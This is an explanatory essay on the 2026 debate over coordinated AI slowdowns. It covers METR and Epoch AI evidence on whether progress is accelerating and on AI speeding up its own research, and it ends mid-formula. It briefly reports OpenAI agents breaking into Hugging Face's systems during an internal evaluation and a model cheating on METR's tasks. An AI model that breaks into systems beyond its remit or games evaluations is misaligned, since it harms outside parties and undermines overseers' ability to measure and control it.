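# Does accelerating AI progress justify coordinated restraint by AI developers?

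## What does it mean for AI developers to hold back together?

Coordinated restraint is a proposal for the companies building the most capable AI systems to slow down together, each on condition that the others do. Campaigners have asked for something like it since at least 2023. Over about two days in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, came out in favour of slowing down, arguing that AI was improving faster than the work of making it safe.

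The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, released or not. Only a few companies build them. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and xAI makes Grok. Meta, which makes the Muse models, is trying to keep up. All of these American companies have Chinese competitors.

### Training, internal use and release

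A developer can hold back at three stages: training, internal use, and release. During training, the company uses a large cluster of chips to train the model on huge amounts of text and other data (pre-training), then trains it further until it behaves roughly as intended. Staff then use the model internally, testing it and increasingly having it write code and run experiments for the next model. Release, when customers get access, may come much later or not at all.

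An AI model can be dangerous before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard noted that this happened during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, while the agents were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI puts on its public products. Delaying a product launch does not prevent this kind of accident. It also does little to slow AI progress, because developers can use an unreleased model to help build its successor.

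### From a late release to a ban

Restraint here means any choice to train, use or release models later or less than a developer could. The mildest form is to delay a release or limit access to selected customers. The developer can still use the model itself. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had held back its Muse technology over safety and security concerns, according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*.

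A waiting period bars one part of that internal use. For a set time after training, the developer may not use the new model to improve future ones. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a 14-day waiting period, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*.

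Pacing, a broader idea, means slowing the improvement of frontier models without stopping it. Most participants in the 2026 debate prefer the word to "pause". Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies would keep training models but take adequate time to align them (make their behaviour match what people intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators would confirm this. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects progress under pacing to stay rapid but be "slower than it otherwise could be" (Boston 25 News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*). That definition is awkward because it measures restraint against a speed that nobody ever observes, so from outside, a developer that is pacing itself may look just like one that has run into technical trouble.

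A pause is easier to recognise, because developers stop training more capable models for a time, though other work can continue. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in 2023, explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that it did not mean to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

A ban has no end date, or ends only when some condition holds. For example, the institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI far more intelligent than humans until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. The ranking from delay to ban is only approximate, since holding back a release for a year could easily burden a company more than a two-week waiting period.

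### Alone or together

A developer can take most of these steps by itself. OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and no rival had to agree. Under coordinated restraint, each developer or country slows on the condition that the others do too. The reason for this condition is competition. As Business Standard explained, a slowdown may look rational if every major developer joins, but a single company will struggle to keep one up while it believes a rival is still accelerating.

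The condition also makes restraint harder to arrange. Each party needs a way to check whether the others are complying. The deal must also be legal, and competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they do. Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver; Altman replied that OpenAI could begin the work without one.

Much of the argument about slowing down is confused because people do not say which kind of restraint they mean. In November 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first. That reason counts against an American pause only if China does not join it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted Amodei to say outright whether he would favour a pause that included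 all relevant parties. Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would apply whether or not China joined.

### How the proposal arose

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Its 31,810 signatories included Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX.

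Amodei thought at the time that the idea made little sense, and he has since explained that he did not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently as agents or deceive people very effectively, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger models.

The next big appeal came from AI developers' own employees. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise. By mid-September, 1,386 had signed. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the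 US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed for a deliberate slowdown.

The tech employees asked for the ability to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. They did not ask for a pause or any slowing yet. According to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks of advanced AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the statement as companies, though OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

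The letter's signatories are more impressive for their seniority than for their breadth. Amodei, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI all signed. But Anthropic's staff supplied 533 of the 1,134 names on launch day, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* cites a rough calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the early signatures by LinkedIn headcounts and estimated that 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

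The 1,386 signatories disagree with one another, sometimes sharply, and not all of them favour slowing down. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether slowing would ever be necessary, but signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan. Danny Sawyer of Google was more sceptical. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control* reported his view that pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that a planned approach is better than a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start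 designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the statement was much too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately.

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 went further than the statement he had signed in July, which called only for developers to prepare for a slowdown. He now wanted them to slow down, for two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic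 damage.

He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to its staff, systems and records. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all.

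Altman and Musk replied the same day. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* put all three endorsements within 48 hours of the essay. The three men endorsed a direction more than a plan. Hassabis tied his endorsement to his own proposal for an industry-funded standards body, while Musk preferred to have competitors test each other's models before release.

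Others objected almost at once:

- President Donald Trump called the warnings exaggerated and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).
- Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN that China would overtake the United States during a moratorium.
- David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, told the companies to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission.
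- Zuckerberg argued that legal liability and competition already give each laboratory reason enough to move at a safe pace by itself.
- Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that market forces made new laws unnecessary.
- Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, saw a cartel of dominant firms asking for permission to bend competition rules.
- Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unrestrained race is dangerous but denied that the industry, least of all the company currently winning, should police itself.

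Satya Nadella of Microsoft stood somewhere in between, welcoming "deliberate pacing" so long as a handful of companies did not control it.

Sacks, Zuckerberg and Huang do not object to a company holding back by itself. Huang even advised developers to run as fast as they can and to stop if a product seems out of control. But all three reject the need for a joint arrangement and for new rules to support it.

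### The argument in four premises

Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, found three claims implicit in the July statement: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good way to address them. An option is fairly cheap, and a moderate chance of needing it may be enough to justify it. The case for actually slowing down, together and because progress is accelerating, has to carry more weight. It rests on four premises:

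1. AI progress is accelerating. The rate of improvement is itself rising, which is a stronger claim than that progress is fast.
2. Acceleration raises the stakes of each decision to train, use or release a model.
3. The time gained by slowing down would reduce risk by more than it costs.
4. Developers can slow down together without losing the lead to less careful ones.

Evidence can count for or against each of these claims. The scores of successive models show whether progress has sped up. The stakes depend partly on what models can do and how long their developers have to test them. The value of extra time depends on what safety researchers could achieve with it, weighed against the delay to medicines and other benefits. Evidence about the lead includes how many months the careful developers are ahead of everyone else and whether anyone could detect cheating.

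The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. If progress is fast but steady, safety work that keeps up this year has a fair chance of keeping up next year, and acceleration gives no new reason to slow down. Soares would still want to stop, but because of where AI development is heading, whatever its speed. If progress is accelerating but each new model adds little danger, some haste is acceptable. If the stakes are rising but nobody can make good use of the extra months, a slowdown only postpones the same risks. And if only the careful developers slow down, less careful ones will build dangerous systems nearly as soon.

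An argument that needs four premises to hold is weaker than it seems when each one sounds plausible. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance and treats them as independent should put the chance that all four hold at 0.8⁴, or about 41%. But the premises are not independent. The faster progress accelerates, the more capability a developer gives up by pausing for three months while a rival continues, so strong evidence for the first premise can make the fourth harder to satisfy.

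## Has AI progress sped up?

To check Amodei's claim that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, researchers need a measure that works for both weak and strong models. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, work poorly for this because the best models score close to zero when a benchmark is new and close to 100% a year or two later.

Researchers mostly rely on two longer-lasting measures of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Both measures show that progress sped up in 2024. The evidence for a further acceleration in 2026 is weaker, partly because METR's tests have become too easy for the best models.

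### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring AI models in units of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR announced the paper, it explained that AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with any single step.

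METR first times professionals it has hired in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. They earn extra for speed or success, according to emptysqua.re's *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, and they fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run past eight hours. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one slow person raises less than they would raise an ordinary average. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

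Next, METR runs each model on the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, staff connect the model to software tools, let it attempt every task six times, and check suspicious runs for cheating. They then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(α × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, and α sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR uses the same curve to find the 80% horizon, which is a shorter task length.

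A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, though people often misread it as how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person in the comparison is like a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, and an experienced employee might need far less time. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

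### Why a steep curve may not be accelerating

A quantity with a constant doubling time climbs more and more steeply on an ordinary chart. METR therefore plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height and a constant doubling time produces a straight line. Acceleration here means that the doubling time is getting shorter, which bends the line upward.

If the best model today has a time horizon of one hour and that horizon doubles every seven months, the best model a year from now would have a horizon of about 3.3 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, it would reach about 10.8 hours in a year, which would take two years at the slower pace.

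In METR's original data, which covered models from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled at a nearly steady rate, about every seven months. In January 2026 METR published new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170. On the new set of tasks, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old set. Counting only from 2024, it had doubled every 89 days on the new set, compared with 109 on the old. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

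Some of that revision reflects the choice of tasks. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the trend line now starts lower and ends higher. The confidence intervals for the two post-2023 doubling times also overlap (107 to 161 days on the new tasks, 129 to 211 on the old). But on both sets of tasks, the doubling time is shorter when the trend is measured from a later date, which is consistent with acceleration.

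The table below gives METR's estimates for some leading models. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the January revision. The estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
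| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
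| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

### How Epoch AI turns many benchmarks into one score

The ECI starts from a large grid of models and benchmarks. There were 37 benchmarks in spring 2026, according to Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The grid has many gaps, since nobody runs every model on every test, and a simple average would penalise whichever models happened to take the hard ones. Epoch AI instead borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together:

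expected score = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. On a benchmark with a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A model two units above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 27%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce the scores in the grid.

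The formula uses only the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b), so adding 100 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change its predictions. The predictions also stay the same if every ability and difficulty is doubled and every discrimination is halved. Epoch AI therefore has to choose a scale. It gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

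In data running to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of 90%. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. The pace of progress is also roughly the same on both measures. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 8 points a year means a doubling every 7.5 months, and 15 points a year means one every four months.

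Gradual acceleration on the ECI is hard to establish because the scale is arbitrary. If a point near the top represents a smaller improvement than a point near the bottom, correcting for this could turn a gentle upward curve into a straight line. A sudden bend is harder to attribute to the scale. Points just before and just after it should represent about the same improvement, so the correction would leave the ratio of the slopes before and after the bend about the same.

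However, the size of the 2024 bend is partly due to GPT-4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, while no other model has led for much more than three months. The best score rose by only about 1.5 points between GPT-4's release and April 2024, then by almost 27 points in the next 19 months. Because GPT-4 was so far ahead, progress looks slow in the year after its release and fast afterwards. From GPT-4's release to Gemini 3 Pro's in November 2025, the best score rose by about 10.5 points a year, which is faster than 8 but well short of 15.

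### Testing eight curves

The most careful public test of acceleration so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It covers four measures:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools.

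Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time in years and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet at a break | constant, or changes once |
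| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | keeps rising |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI therefore used expanding-window cross-validation to compare how well the curves predicted scores that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, predicted the later scores and recorded the errors. They then added one more data point, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. They had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months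 after the last data point in each fit.

Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for example by keeping only record-setting models or by filling in a value for every day. This matters because a company that splits one improvement into several releases can appear to be progressing faster. Epoch AI then removed single observations or blocks of days to see whether a different curve would fit best. It describes this last step as approximate and does not present it as a formal statistical test.

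Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, compared with a single line fitted from 2023 onward. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models are trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI released a preview of its first one, o1, in September 2024. These models started from a higher level than others and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the continuously rising curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

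The label "reasoning" covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including much greater use of computing power on each answer and more reliance on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing correct results. The data cannot separate the effects of these changes. The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, since nobody in June 2024 could have drawn a line for a kind of model that did not yet exist.

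WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its data best and no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on problems like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. It also points out that the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a change of speed would be hard to detect. On its own, this result is weak evidence against acceleration, but a good reason not to assume that every ability sped up together.

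### A step up or a continuing climb

If the reasoning split is right, AI progress sped up once, around 2024, and has been fast but steady since. If the quadratic, exponential or hyperbolic curve is right, progress is still speeding up. The two possibilities look almost the same over a year or so.

If the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is now rising by 15 points a year and that rate stays constant, it will gain 15 points in the next year and 60 in four years. If the rate instead doubles every two years, the index will gain about 18 points in the next year and 130 in four. The difference after one year is only three points, which is smaller than the uncertainty in a typical score. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's confidence interval runs from 151.5 to 158.4.

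A hyperbolic curve is more extreme. If the next doubling of the time horizon takes 3.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all future doublings together take 3.5/(1 − 0.9), or 35 months, so the predicted horizon becomes infinite in under three years. The pattern would have to break before then, but a developer could not rely on much warning.

Safety researchers could match a one-time jump in the pace of AI progress with a one-time increase in effort, but if the pace keeps rising, they will have to keep increasing their effort to keep up.

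Progress may even slow down again. The early-2026 post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, against roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers would not be able to keep scaling up reinforcement learning as quickly. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power for it can easily increase the amount tenfold, but once the share reaches half, further growth has to come mostly from buying more chips.

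### Could the bend come from the tests?

METR's measure assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. William Fithian (2026) tested this assumption with 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found one large exception, which is that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

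The best models crossed that easy stretch between early 2023 and early 2025, which overlaps with the apparent acceleration. But it cannot explain the faster progress that followed. The doubling time was about seven months from GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of about two seconds, to GPT-4 in 2023. It was under four months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, when the horizon was already above 30 minutes. Adjusting for Fithian's result makes progress in 2023 and 2024 look slower and the later speed-up look larger.

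Another flaw could affect both METR's measure and the ECI. METR's shortest tasks take about one step, while the longer ones take many steps in a row. If a model's success rate on each step improves from 95% to 99%, its success rate on a one-step task rises by four percentage points, but its success rate on a 20-step task rises from about 36% (0.95²⁰) to about 82% (0.99²⁰). Steady improvement on individual steps could therefore look like acceleration once the best models move from short tasks to long ones.

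The ECI has a similar weakness. From 2024, researchers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where reasoning models are strongest. The ECI formula adjusts for each test's difficulty and sensitivity, but it assumes that scores on every test follow the same S-shaped curve. If that assumption is wrong, the change of tests could produce a bend in the trend around when reasoning models appeared. The agreement between METR and Epoch AI would then be much weaker confirmation than it seems. WeirdML, a single benchmark that did not change partway through, shows no bend.

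This objection lowers confidence that some underlying ability sped up, but it matters less to someone who cares about what models can do in practice. A model that can suddenly finish 20-step tasks is more useful and more dangerous, even if its performance on each step improved smoothly.

### Measurements at the top of the scale

METR's newest numbers are also its least certain. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot, but very long tasks are scarce. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for five of those and relies on estimates for the other 26. Just five tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

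A small change in the results can greatly change such an estimate. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%. A curve through those two points is very flat, with α at about 0.5. If the model succeeded on 55% of 14-hour tasks instead of 50%, its 50% horizon would be more than 20 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." He concludes from the wide interval for Opus 4.6 that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

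Cheating by models also makes progress harder to measure. Metavert reports that in June 2026 METR said it could not give a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on the tasks. When METR updated its list in May, it had published no time horizons for several other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The doubling time is much more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data on 29 November to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number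 doesn't change how quickly they double.

If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and METR would be underestimating how fast time horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### The jump at Claude Mythos

The strongest public sign of a second acceleration came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after releasing Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Todd writes, Mythos represented about six months of normal progress in two months. But outside estimates placed Mythos roughly on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index.

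The two readings rest largely on the same scores. The outside estimate converts Anthropic's results to Epoch AI's scale so that they can be compared with those of OpenAI's and Google's models. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so part of its acceleration may have been catching up, which doesn't make the frontier advance faster.

Anthropic had little data, so its estimate of the speed-up depended heavily on which model it took as the start of the faster trend. Progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, returned to the old trend.

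Todd considers four explanations for the jump. It could be a fluke, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times larger. A developer can reach future capabilities early by scaling up this much, but it can't do so every two months. The jump could also mean that models have begun to learn general skills for long tasks, or that AI is making Anthropic's researchers far more productive. Either of these would let the faster pace continue. Todd finds the fluke and the extra compute most plausible but doesn't rule out the others.

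Todd also said that if Mythos had an 80% horizon of about six hours on METR's test, this would confirm that six months of progress had happened in two months. The chart that Naam reproduces puts the horizon at four hours. That is below Todd's threshold but about four times his figure for Opus 4.6, so the test did not settle the question.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus criticized the reaction to Mythos, arguing that a model that fails half the time is not reliable and that METR's tasks cover only software. Both are good reasons not to read a 16-hour time horizon as the ability to replace a worker for two days. But they have little bearing on whether progress has sped up, because METR finds that time horizons grow at very similar rates at 50% and 80% success.

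### From tests to real work

A computer can check the answers to METR's tasks and to most of the benchmarks showing acceleration. Developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, so models should improve fastest at them. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human testers are a small, biased sample. The tasks rarely penalise mistakes or require careful use of limited resources, and none involves working with other people or AI agents. METR acknowledges these differences from real work, and found that its agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

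Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. METR tried to address the problem on 20 November 2026 with an update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Continued exponential growth is a straight line on METR's chart, so it is evidence of fast progress but does not by itself show that progress has sped up.

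Data from inside AI companies offer a check on the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which means it doubled roughly every five months. The estimate is crude because the March value lies outside the range of the data and the work researchers give to agents may have changed. Still, it suggests that models are improving quickly on real work too, though from a much lower level than on METR's tasks. Seven months of data are not enough to show whether progress has sped up.

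Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and reality is large and growing. He estimates that AI can complete tasks of about nine minutes in Google's internal research and 16 minutes in OpenAI's with 80% success. Horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task lengths on how long newcomers to a project take, while an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Naam's comparison also relies on extrapolated horizons rather than ones METR measured. He makes a strong case against treating benchmark horizons as descriptions of real research, but a weaker one against the finding that progress sped up in 2024.

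Todd found that revenue, which is harder to game than a benchmark, was also accelerating. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. When two companies grow at different steady rates, their combined growth rate rises as the faster one makes up more of the total, even if neither company accelerates.

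All these public measurements can miss developers' strongest models, which are often unreleased. Public models alone are consistent with a single step up at Mythos, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but adding Anthropic's internal models points to a faster trend that has continued. The internal results come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

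## Is AI speeding up its own development?

Amodei attributed the faster progress of 2026 to AI systems helping to build their successors. This cause matters as much as the speed, because if AI makes AI research faster, each improvement could help bring about the next, and the pace could keep rising. Hiring many more researchers would instead give a company one boost, after which it would settle at a new pace.

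Recursive self-improvement still depends on human researchers, though in its full form it would involve none. Some accounts, including The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, use the term only for the full form, so people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

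Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. But new ideas get harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

A simple growth model expresses this with one number, the returns parameter r, which is how many times AI's research ability doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total makes AI four times as able. If r is 0.5, the total has to quadruple for ability to double.

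Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that research speed is proportional to AI's ability. Each doubling of ability then doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three go as follows.

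| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

When r is 2, progress is hyperbolic. All future doublings together take about 41 months, so a limit outside the model, such as the number of chips, would have to slow progress before then. When r is 1, progress is fast but steady. When r is 0.5, the feedback loop fades, and the fourth doubling takes eight years.

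The bottom row is less reassuring than it looks, because companies keep adding chips and staff. Suppose these additions alone would double AI's ability once a year. With r at 0.5, each of those doublings speeds up research enough to add half a doubling, which adds a quarter, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 doublings a year, so progress settles at twice the pace that chips and staff alone would produce. Finding that AI has doubled the pace of progress therefore doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. The evidence for that would have to be a pace that keeps rising by more than the growth in chips and staff could explain.

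### The bottleneck argument

Sceptics of a runaway loop point out that AI cannot speed up every part of research. If AI makes a share p of research time s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

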